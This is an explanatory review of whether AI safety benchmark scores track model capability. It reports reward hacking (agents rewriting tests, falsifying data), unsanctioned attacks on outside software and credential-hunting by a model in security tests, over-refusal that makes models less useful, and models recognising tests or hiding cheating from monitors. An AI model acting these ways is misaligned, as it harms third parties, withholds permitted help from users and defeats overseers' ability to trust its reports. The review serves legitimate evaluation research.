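An ordinary score counts how many items a model passes. Item response theory instead estimates how each item behaves. In the version used here, the chance that a model passes an item is

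chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ describes the model, and a and b describe the item. The number b is the item's difficulty: a model whose θ equals b passes half the time. The number a, called discrimination, controls how sharply the item separates models on either side of that point. Take an item with b = 0 and a = 2. A model with θ = 1 passes it 88% of the time and a model with θ = −1 only 12%. If a were 0.5, the chances would be 62% and 38%, and the item would tell us much less about which model we were looking at.

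A computer estimates these numbers by searching for the values that best fit the whole table of passes and failures. Psychologists call θ "ability", but that name is misleading here. Passing an item usually means refusing a harmful request, so a model's θ describes its tendency to refuse rather than its skill.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this separately for each benchmark, which gave every model eight values of θ. They then took the 134 models with complete data and used factor analysis, a relative of the principal component analysis explained above, to look for a few hidden factors that would reproduce the correlations between the eight sets of values.

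One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. The researchers settled on three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in reverse | Refusing harmful requests, and often harmless ones that look harmful |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Answering truthfully, and responding safely to risky questions |
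| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | Handling blunt harmful requests and sensitive health questions as the tests reward |

The third factor has the weakest support. One statistical criterion indicated two factors rather than three, and the researchers regard only "at least two" as robust. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two of the eight benchmarks scored by searching the answer for set phrases, so the factor may partly reflect the scoring method. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format are sometimes more strongly linked than benchmarks on the same subject.

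The study included no capability test, so it can't show directly whether any factor follows capability, but its results do limit the possibilities. Refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. When two quantities are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with any third quantity can't add up to more than 1. So if truthfulness correlated with capability at 0.8, refusal strictness could correlate with it at no more than about 0.6 in either direction. At most one of the two can be close to a capability score. The 2024 results suggest that truthfulness is the more likely candidate, but TruthfulQA's correlation with capability depended heavily on how it was scored, and this study used yet another scoring method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released their data, so anyone with capability scores for the same models could test this directly.

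Refusal strictness can change while capability stays the same. In one experiment, researchers added an instruction telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction was added to every item, the models' θ on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69, enough to raise a model's chance of passing an item with a discrimination of 1 from 50% to 84%. The part of a score that capability can't explain is therefore not a reliable measure of effort. A developer can raise its score on refusal tests by making its model refuse more of everything, which takes little work and makes the model less useful. This raises scores on HarmBench but lowers them on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests. Averaging the two partly cancels the effect of strictness, while an average dominated by tests like HarmBench favours the strictest model.

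### Narrow and wide panels

*HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, October 2026) is a set of 400 messages from fictional people whose circumstances rule out the obvious advice. In one, a student in the United States can't attend her father's burial because of a travel ban she doesn't mention. A model that misses this may suggest an emergency visa. An AI judge rates each reply from 1 to 5 on several scales. The "Capability" scale, which I will call feasibility to avoid confusion with the model's capability, measures whether the user could follow the advice. Two other scales measure whether the advice would be physically and socially safe to follow.

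Iranmanesh and colleagues conclude that safety does not follow capability. In their results, stronger models gave much more feasible advice, but it was not reliably safer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on feasibility but 0.09 points lower on safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 0.61 points over Gemini 3 Flash on feasibility and only 0.11 on safety. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.49 points higher than GPT-5.5 on safety, but most of that gain was in physical safety.

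In their full table of results, feasibility and average safety correlate at 0.92 across all 15 models, but only at 0.65 without the four weakest. Both figures are probably somewhat inflated, since the same judge rated the same replies on both scales. Feasibility is also only a rough stand-in for general capability. The drop still illustrates range restriction, the effect of a narrow panel described above.

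The size of the effect is easy to work out. Suppose that in a wide panel capability accounts for a share r² of the variance in a safety score, and everything else accounts for the remaining 1 − r². In a narrower panel, where capability is only k times as spread out, the first part shrinks to k²r² and the second stays the same. The new correlation is therefore

k × r / √(k²r² + 1 − r²)

The spread of feasibility among the 11 stronger models in *HearsayBench* is 0.59 times its spread in the whole panel. The formula for range restriction predicts a correlation of 0.81 for these models, so the narrower range explains some of the drop to 0.65. With only 11 models, the rest of the drop could easily be chance.

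Range restriction could also account for the Institute's result. If resistance to attack correlated with capability at 0.8 in a wide panel, and the competition's models were a quarter as spread out, we would expect a correlation of 0.32, almost exactly what the Institute found. But range restriction is a poor explanation for the *PropensityBench* result, because that panel ranges from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to o3.

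### Other reasons why the results differ

The table compares the correlations, with signs set so that a positive number means stronger or newer models are safer. It also includes *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), a study of 72 models that found fewer safety violations in more recent releases. The 95% ranges are calculated as if every model were independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

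| Study | Models | Measure of strength | Measure of safety | Correlation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *PropensityBench* | 12 | User votes | Avoiding a forbidden tool | 0.10 | −0.50 to 0.64 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 19 | GPQA | Resisting attacks | 0.31 | −0.17 to 0.67 |
| *Robotic Health Attendant Control* | 72 | Release date | Avoiding violations | 0.61 | 0.44 to 0.74 |
| Iranmanesh and colleagues | 15 | Feasibility of advice | Safety of advice | 0.92 | 0.78 to 0.97 |

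Each of these studies measures capability differently, and user votes are a particularly loose measure. Ren and colleagues counted the same site, then called Chatbot Arena, among their safety benchmarks and found that it had a correlation of 0.621 with their capabilities score. If the true correlation between safety and capability were 0.8, and the part of the user rating unrelated to capability were also unrelated to safety, a study based on user votes would find a correlation of about 0.5, which is within the margin of error of *PropensityBench*.

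Release date has the opposite problem, because it also reflects any growth in safety work, an objection shash42 raised about the 2024 panel. In the health attendant study, violations fell steadily with release date among Claude and GPT models and less consistently among Gemini and Qwen models, while Llama models had high violation rates even at 70 billion parameters. The researchers took this as a sign that a developer's data and training methods matter more than model size.

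A correlation with capability can be hidden when most models score near the limit of a benchmark's scale. In the benchmark built from the attack competition, one attempt per scenario got models to break the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. After 10 attempts, the rate was close to 100% for most models, which left almost no differences for capability or anything else to explain. Random noise also weakens correlations. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues put the same questions to the same models again, the pass or fail result changed on a median of 2.8% of items for Do-Not-Answer and 25% for TruthfulQA.

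### Which tests still follow capability

The correlation with general capability is clearest for tests that a model passes by understanding something. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ ranks models more like reasoning tests do than like other bias tests do, which agrees with the 2024 result for the half of BBQ that tests reading. Wang and colleagues found that R-Judge, in which a model has to spot unsafe behaviour in records of other agents, also belongs in this group. The correlation is weaker for tests of whether a model chooses the safe or the harmful action, though this evidence comes from small panels of models. *PropensityBench* shows how far a model's behaviour can differ from its understanding. When asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools, models answered "no" more than 99% of the time, and then used them in almost half of the scenarios.

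As with AgentHarm, agents can seem safe in tests because they lack skill. Li and colleagues cite WASP, a test of web-browsing agents in which attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents were often too incompetent to finish what the attacker wanted. WASP calls this "security by incompetence". Of the 40 agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues reviewed, 24 measure only safety, not whether the agent can do useful work.

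## Risky behaviours that increase as models get stronger

An agent can look safe because it lacks skill, so a developer that releases a more capable model may get a worse safety score despite doing no less safety work. In some tests, researchers have found that stronger models are more likely to flatter users, cheat on tasks and attack computer systems, but other tests of each behaviour have found the opposite.

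A trend's implications for developers depend on which models the researchers compared. Within a family of models that one company built in much the same way, a trend across sizes probably comes from size rather than differences in safety effort, but it may be specific to that company's methods. Comparing models from different developers shows whether a trend holds more widely, but the developers of the stronger models may also put more or less effort into safety. Comparing successive releases from one developer keeps the developer the same, but a new release usually brings new data, training methods and safety work along with greater capability.

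Results also depend on whether researchers count every attempted harmful act or only those that succeed. Counting every attempt gives a better measure of a model's willingness to cause harm, although a model that can't spot an opportunity won't attempt anything.

A fall in the rate of a harmful behaviour is often easier to interpret than a rise. If the behaviour takes skill and a stronger model does it less often, greater ability can't be the reason. The stronger model may be less willing, or it may have recognised the test or solved the task honestly without needing a shortcut.

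### Sycophancy and model size

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) recounts that Perez and colleagues (2022) used language models to write large numbers of test questions, and found that larger models more often repeated a user's preferred answer. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) reports the same for Google's PaLM models. The researchers measured how often a model's answer matched the user's view on questions about philosophy, politics and language research. Sycophancy rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0% from 62 billion to 540 billion.

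Differences between developers can't explain this rise in sycophancy, but greater ability might. To side with a user, a model has to identify the user's view and work out which answer fits it. A larger model may do this better without having a stronger tendency to please. Training also mattered. PaLM models that Google had tuned to follow instructions were more sycophantic than untuned versions, and Perez and colleagues had likewise found that training on human ratings increased sycophancy in Anthropic's models.

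Later results are mixed. *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers* (2024) challenged models' answers to see whether the models would back down, and found that sycophancy rose with size among Alibaba's Qwen models but not clearly among Meta's Llama-2 models. In Ren and colleagues' 2024 panel, stronger models still scored as more sycophantic. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) reported that larger models held their position for more turns under pressure and changed it less often.

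*SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the steepest decline in sycophancy with model size. It tested small models that score pictures of fantasy characters, and sycophancy had a correlation of −0.96 with the logarithm of model size. The reported p-value implies that only six models were tested. The larger models' scores also matched the pictures better, so their lower sycophancy may simply reflect better vision.

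These studies used different tests, so they don't show that one trend reversed. "Sycophancy" may also not be a single behaviour. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) followed five lineages of open models through their training, measuring 13 checkpoints (saved versions). Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent from base models but present in every checkpoint after post-training. Developers' choices therefore have a good chance of affecting results on a benchmark for dropping answers, because post-training introduces that behaviour. A benchmark for deference starts from a tendency that models have before any safety work begins.

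### The Inverse Scaling Prize

Sycophancy in 2022 was an example of inverse scaling, in which results get worse as models get larger or stronger. To find more examples, McKenzie and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest with a grand prize of $100,000. Entrants submitted a set of text-completion questions, an argument for why the task mattered, and graphs of how OpenAI's GPT-3 models of different sizes performed on it. Because entrants were looking for tasks on which larger models did worse, their successes show that inverse scaling exists but provide little evidence of how common it is.

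*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested eleven tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize on models up to the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Performance kept getting worse with size on only four tasks. On six, it fell and then recovered in the largest model. The paper suggests that these tasks contain an easier task that acts as a distraction. On this explanation, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models do the easier one well, and the largest can ignore it and do what the question asks. When the prompt included one worked example, none of the tasks still showed a steady decline.

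A U-shaped trend makes it hard to compare developers fairly. Suppose three developers put equal effort into safety and release a weak, a middling and a strong model. The middling model gets the worst safety score, so its developer looks the most careless. When that developer releases a stronger model, the new model scores better, and the developer may seem to have become more careful.

TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, may have followed a similar pattern. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) cites it as an early case in which larger models gave more false answers. By 2024, its multiple-choice version was among the benchmarks whose scores rose most closely with capability, though developers had also changed how they trained their models.

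Inverse scaling still occurs. The same 2025 paper describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer, so extra computing power can hurt performance after training as well as during it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found that larger models did worse on 115 of 1,485 ordinary benchmark problems, or 7.7%. The reported effect is very large, but the researchers calculated it only on the problems where larger models had done worse, so it was almost certain to be large. The problems also test reading, science and arithmetic, not safety. Inverse scaling on a minority of items can still affect a safety score if the benchmark's designers happened to choose such items.

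### Cheating on tasks

Much recent work concerns reward hacking, which means getting a good score in a way the task's designer did not intend. For example, a programming agent might rewrite the tests its program has to pass instead of fixing the program.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made such cheating easy to detect by altering the tests in programming tasks from two established benchmarks to contradict the written instructions. They told models to follow the instructions and not to change the tests. A program that followed the instructions could not pass, so the pass rate was the cheating rate. On tasks that involved repairing real software, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test had a wrong expected result and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained puzzles with one wrong expected result, it cheated 2.9% of the time. Zhong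 and colleagues concluded from results on eight models that stronger models generally cheat more.

This rise could reflect greater ability, because the pass rate doesn't count failed attempts to cheat. Two other results suggest that skill matters. On the software repairs, models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks, perhaps because they had to understand the software before they could get around the tests. Giving them better tools raised both their honest performance and their cheating.

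But willingness to cheat clearly matters too, and it depends heavily on the instructions. When Zhong and colleagues gave loose instructions on the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 and OpenAI's older o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. Strict instructions to stop and report faulty tests cut the rate to 1% for GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, and 33% for o3, with no significant change in how well they did on the original puzzles. On software repairs, with similarly strict instructions, GPT-5 cheated slightly more often than o3, at 54% compared with 49%.

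Models that cheat at similar rates can respond differently when given an alternative to cheating. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of these repairs, about as often as GPT-5 and o3. When Zhong and colleagues gave the models a way to stop and ask for human help, GPT-5's rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, while Opus 4.1's fell much less.

Successive Anthropic releases go against the general trend. Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less on these tasks than the older, weaker Sonnet 3.7. The tasks had no honest solution, so the newer models can't have cheated less by solving more of them honestly. Lower skill doesn't explain the difference either, since the newer models were stronger. Training is the most likely reason, although the study can't rule out that the newer models were better at recognising a test.

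On tasks that models can solve honestly, stronger models often cheat less:

- *EvilGenie* (2025) found that reward hacking generally declined as models solved more of its programming problems, and that it declined over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. GPT-5 and o4-mini hacked more on ambiguous problems, but there were only nine of those.
- In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at 88.5% and 86.2% of tasks and never cheated. The highest rate, 13.9%, belonged to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained to reason almost entirely by trial and error.
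- *SpecBench* (2026) compares how well programs do on tests that the agent can see and on tests that it can't. The gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge.

A decline in cheating on solvable tasks doesn't necessarily mean that stronger models are better behaved. If two models each cheat on 30% of the tasks they can't solve, one that solves 50 tasks in 100 will cheat on 15, while one that solves 90 will cheat on only 3. The stronger model looks more honest only because it fails less often. *EvilGenie* also raises the possibility that reward hacking may only have moved to harder tasks. Task difficulty could also explain why *ImpossibleBench* found a rise where other studies found a decline. When every task is impossible, strong models can't pass without cheating either, and they are better at it than weak ones.

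Other experiments support parts of this explanation. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five leading models played text-based games, and most cheated more as the games got harder. But *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that small models cheated less on harder programming problems, and suggested that cheating successfully had also become harder. Harder tasks can therefore give a model more reason to cheat while also making cheating less likely to succeed.

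The need to cheat can't explain everything, however. The two Claude models that never cheated in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* still failed more than a tenth of the tasks. *SpecBench* has a different problem, because its gap between visible and hidden test results partly measures competence. Nearly all models passed the visible tests, and the weaker ones fell short on the hidden tests because their programs were brittle, which can happen without any cheating.

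The newest figures vary a lot between developers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In November 2026, the rates were 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. All four are recent models from leading developers, so capability would need a very steep effect to explain gaps this large, and differences in training are a more likely cause.

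### Attempted cheating in AISI's security tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its own tests of hacking skill, in which models search for a hidden string of text in a simulated computer system. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the scope of the task. Another AI model read the records of each run and flagged any attempts to cheat. AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked, so greater skill should affect its figures less than it affects those from *ImpossibleBench*.

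All five OpenAI and Anthropic models tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The rate for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol was slightly lower, at 12.6%, according to the website 0dev. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives a rate of 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

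AISI found no clear trend in cheating with capability and concluded that training substantially shapes cheating. That is plausible, but five models are too few to show that capability has no effect. Even a rank correlation of 0.9 would not be statistically significant by the usual standard in a sample that small. AISI also describes its rates as lower bounds, because the monitoring model may miss some attempts. If stronger models hide their cheating better, as AISI warns they might, actual cheating could rise with capability while the detected rate stays flat.

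### GPT-6 Astra and earlier OpenAI models

In the summer of 2026, AI agents went beyond simulations and attacked real systems during security tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one July case in which agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test. AISI then built a test for this behaviour and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

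AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a test in which AISI asked the model to complete a difficult security exercise and recorded whether it attacked software projects outside the exercise. Other AI models simulated everything it encountered, so nobody was harmed. AISI also switched off the filters OpenAI normally uses to block such actions, to see what the model would do by itself.

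Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on a smaller set, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, reports. From these figures alone, OpenAI would seem to have become much less careful. Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new safety work at every stage of Astra's training, and in most of the card's comparisons Astra behaved better than Sol:

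| Behaviour | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed an attack on an outside software project | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attacked an off-limits system planted near a very hard task | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in simulated office work | OpenAI | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Falsified data in a simulated research task | Apollo Research | 36% | 0.17% |

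Greater ability could account for some of the rise in AISI's test, which counted completed attacks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the two models were almost level at evasion, at 52% and 51%, but that Astra averaged 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities and Sol 85%. That second gap would grow over a series of steps. If both models were equally willing to attack, and every step was as hard for them as finding and exploiting a vulnerability in Irregular's tests, Astra's greater skill would raise the rate from Sol's 6.3% to about 14% over five steps. It would take nine or ten steps to reach the 29.2% that AISI found. Nobody knows how many hard steps the simulated attacks involved, so skill alone could explain the result, but Astra may also have been more willing to attack.

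Astra's attack rate also depended heavily on how it interpreted its instructions. In the ten scenarios most likely to provoke an attack, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI said more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, the rate fell to 4 of 49, although the model's skill was the same. Astra often asked for permission first, and the only reply was an automatic message telling it to use its best judgment, which it sometimes took as a yes. OpenAI's card gives different figures from AISI's testing, with attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention the internet and 2 of 500 when they ruled it out. The rate evidently depends too much on the scenarios and their wording to be a general measure of how dangerous the model is.

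OpenAI's test with the planted system provides better evidence about willingness, because the usual explanations for a decline don't apply. Astra never attacked the planted system, although breaking in should have been easier for a stronger model than it was for Sol. The break-in was about as hard as some of the easier problems in the benchmark OpenAI had adapted. Astra also had as much reason as Sol to look for another way, since it solved the assigned task honestly only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI built this test after a real incident involving one of its earlier models, and the company penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in training. Astra may have learned to leave nearby systems alone without learning to leave outside projects alone.

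It is harder to rule out that the models recognised the test. Apollo Research ran the falsification test in the table as part of its work on scheming, which is covert action against the wishes of users or developers. Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs and Sol in 36 of 100. In 41.1% of samples, Astra's written reasoning included the possibility that it was in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. Apollo therefore concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. Recognition could also have made Astra look worse in AISI's test, since a model may not treat an attack as harmful if it takes the targets to be imaginary.

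OpenAI tried to get closer to ordinary use by replaying 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to its programming agent. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. When OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags. Test recognition seems less likely to explain the improvement here than in the other comparisons, although a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Astra was, however, flagged more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials.

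## Experiments that change safety training and hold the model fixed

Researchers can separate the effect of safety training from that of general capability by giving a copy of a model extra safety training and running the same test on the original and the copy. Apart from noise, any difference in score then comes from the extra training.

### Base models and chat models

The 2024 study contains a rough version of this comparison. The capabilities correlation for direct harmful requests was much weaker among chat models than among base models, and Ren and colleagues found the same for jailbreaks, though not for every test:

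| What earns a high safety score | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting direct harmful requests | −65.5% | −18.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by another AI model | −78.7% | −42.8% |
| Resisting jailbreaks made by an algorithm | −61.5% | −28.4% |
| Not echoing the answer the user prefers | −65.6% | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −90.6% | −88.6% |

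A base model continues text. Given a request for bomb instructions, a weak one may ramble, which counts as a failed attack, while a strong one may write something usable, so stronger base models look much less safe. Post-training usually teaches a model to refuse such requests, and refusing takes little skill, so safety scores correlate less with capability. The last two rows fit this explanation. Refusal training doesn't remove dangerous knowledge or stop a model from flattering users, and the correlations in those rows hardly differ between base and chat models.

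This experiment is imperfect, though, because the base and chat models are not exact pairs and the developers used different post-training recipes. Differences between recipes add variation unrelated to capability, which weakens a correlation even if the average model becomes no safer. The correlation also weakens when most models in the panel refuse nearly everything. Attacks on base models often fail because the model writes nonsense, whereas attacks on chat models more often fail because the model refuses. Even if every model were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one for direct requests about one time in twenty.

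### The same model before and after consistency training

Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, started from finished open models and trained copies of them to ignore things that shouldn't affect an answer. In the sycophancy experiment, a frozen copy of the model sees a multiple-choice question by itself. A second copy sees the same question with a remark such as "THE ANSWER IS C", and writes a response. For each token of that response, the method compares the probabilities that the two copies give it:

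difference = log(probability from the copy in training) − log(probability from the frozen copy)

Suppose the remark leads the second copy to give "C" a probability of 0.6, while the frozen copy gives it 0.1. The difference in log probability is log 6, or about 1.8, and training makes the second copy less likely to answer "C". Nobody has to write example answers, because the model learns to respond under pressure as it already does without it. For jailbreaks, the frozen copy sees the plain harmful request, which it refuses, and the second copy sees the same request in disguise.

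| Failure | Models | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the user's wrong answer | Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B, gpt-oss-20b | 10.9% to 18.1% | 6.7% to 8.6% |
| Complying with a fixed set of jailbreaks | Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b | 32%, 38%, 36% | 0%, 0%, 1% |
| Complying with jailbreaks from an adaptive attacker | Same three | 97% on average | Near 0% |

The models didn't become less sycophantic by learning more, since their accuracy on questions without a remark was essentially unchanged. The fixed jailbreaks are a fairly easy test, because the training and test requests came from the same benchmark. The adaptive attacker is harder to defend against, because it is another AI model that Han and colleagues trained separately against each defended model to find attacks that still worked.

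In an earlier experiment, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used a simpler method, which trains a model to answer prompts that contain pressure the way it answers them without the pressure. They tested it on four of Google's Gemma models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, and on a large commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. It reduced sycophancy without lowering scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge.

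However, a training method that works on one model may not work on another. Irpan and colleagues also tried a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. It was very effective against sycophancy in the smallest Gemma model, but gave the worst result of the methods they tried on Gemini. Two developers could do the same safety work and get different scores because their models respond differently.

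### The same training at several model sizes

Researchers have to vary both safety training and model size to see how they interact. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, using the Pythia family of open models, which range from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. They turned the models into classifiers for tasks such as detecting spam email, and attacked them by adding strings of tokens chosen to cause mistakes.

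Without safety training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But in one comparison on spam, attacks succeeded more often against a model more than fifty times the size of the other, and on a task about word length, size made no clear difference.

Howe and colleagues then used adversarial training, repeatedly attacking a model and training it on the attacked examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power. No model reliably resisted attacks that put the added text at the start of the prompt instead of the end. The models were classifiers, not chatbots, so the numbers don't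 apply directly to the products that developers sell.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed these data to find how much computing power it took to reduce attack success on the spam task to 10%. This amount grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much computing power for its defence, although its initial training had used ten times as much. The computing power needed for defence fell from about 0.3% of that used in initial training for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Smaller models had more rounds of training, which may exaggerate the trend. If the trend holds for chatbots, a developer with a large model could match a rival's robustness while using a much smaller share of its computing power on defence.

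Canale also ran a new experiment, using one training recipe on seven Qwen2.5 base models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. It tested how many training examples each model needed to reach a fixed safety target without losing more than two points on MMLU.

| Behaviour | Rate before training, smallest to largest model | Target | Examples needed by a model ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
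| Agreeing with the user's stated view | 61% to 96% | 55% or less | No clear trend |
| Choosing a common falsehood | 53% to 12% | 10% or less | About 90% fewer |
| Choosing a risky answer, such as seeking power | 37% to 48%, with no trend | 5% or less | About 70% fewer |

Sycophancy rose steeply with model size, but correcting it took little training. On the 72-billion-parameter model, 128 to 256 examples were enough in two of three runs, though the third took far more. Ranking these models on sycophancy before training would largely have ranked them by size, but after training all of them could get to about 55%. The correlation between a safety score and capability therefore depends partly on how much safety training developers do.

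The result for falsehoods makes the large models look better than they should, because the largest began only two points from the target. When Canale instead measured how many examples it took to halve each model's own error rate, much of their advantage disappeared. All three tests offered only two answers, and the sycophancy test drew its 2,000 items from 55 questions, so the training may not have changed how the models behave in open conversation.

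### The capability cost of safety training

Safety training can also make a model less capable. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the study of this "alignment tax" to Askell and colleagues in 2021. For models trained to reason at length before answering, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after

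with the tax set to zero if the score doesn't fall.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the effect of safety training on three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters. They trained each on 1,000 harmful questions paired with either short, direct refusals or longer, reasoned responses. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered harmfully and the percentage of GPQA science questions it answered correctly.

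| Model | Safety training | Harmful answers | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | None | 60.4% | 58.59% |
| | Short refusals | 0.8% | 35.35% |
| | Reasoned responses | 30.8% | 51.52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None | 50.7% | 55.56% |
| | Short refusals | 6.3% | 40.40% |
| | Reasoned responses | 42.1% | 54.55% |
| LIMO-32B | None | 29.5% | 49.49% |
| | Short refusals | 1.2% | 34.85% |
| | Reasoned responses | 30.5% | 41.41% |

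Training on short refusals made every model much safer and much worse at science. Training on reasoned responses reduced science performance less but also improved safety less, and LIMO lost eight points on GPQA without becoming any safer. The rates of harmful responses fell to near zero partly because the short refusals and the test questions came from the same collection.

Suppose that one developer released s1.1-32B as it was and another released it after training it on short refusals. The safety training would make the second model both safer and less capable. Outsiders who didn't know that the two models started out identical might conclude that greater capability makes models more harmful. Capability is partly a result of safety choices, which is a problem for any method that adjusts safety scores for capability.

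Training for capability can undo safety work too. All three reasoning models came from the same Qwen model, which gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time. Training it to reason raised that to between 29.5% and 60.4%. A developer that adds reasoning training may have to do more safety work to keep its old score.

How much capability a model loses depends heavily on the training method. When Han and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning on fixed answers to protect gpt-oss-20b against jailbreaks, its scores fell below 10% on GPQA and on tests of mathematics and instruction following. Their own method preserved much more capability. Against sycophancy, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the same model's scores on these tests by 15 to 35 points, and their method lowered them by at most about 7. Their method could still make a model overcautious. When they used it to train Llama-3.1-8B to mention safety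 hazards, the model's score for handling harmless prompts fell from 0.89 to 0.81.

Poor training data causes some of the capability loss from safety training. Irpan and colleagues found that models kept more of their knowledge when they trained on their own answers than on answers written by the older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that imitates a weaker one can lose ability whatever the training is about.

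Sun and colleagues try to keep safety training from harming reasoning. At each training step, they calculate one adjustment to the model that would improve safety and another that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, they remove the part of the safety adjustment that works against reasoning. In a toy model with two parameters, suppose that moving in the direction (1, 0) improves reasoning and moving in the direction (−1, 2) improves safety. The −1 would harm reasoning, so the method drops it and moves by (0, 2) for safety. Sun and colleagues report better safety without loss of general reasoning in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. But they trained the models on mathematics and programming at the same time, which could have hidden a loss caused by the safety training.

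Safety training seems to reduce capability more in small models. In Canale's experiment, the smallest model met its target in only one of six runs on falsehoods and risky answers, because it lost too much capability. Canale also cites older work in which training on human feedback made models below about 10 billion parameters less capable but improved models of 13 billion and 52 billion. Larger models can still lose capability, however, as the 32-billion-parameter models that Huang and colleagues tested did.

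### Working back from a score to a developer's effort

In these experiments, the researchers know how much safety training a model had because they did it themselves. Outsiders who test a released model see only the result, and a good result may have taken very little work. Huang and colleagues trained a model on short refusals for about ten minutes on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which cut harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%. Training on reasoned responses took 50% longer and only halved the rate. Han and colleagues spent about $50 on computing to train three models against sycophancy. Designing a method takes far more work than running it, but a developer can copy a published one.

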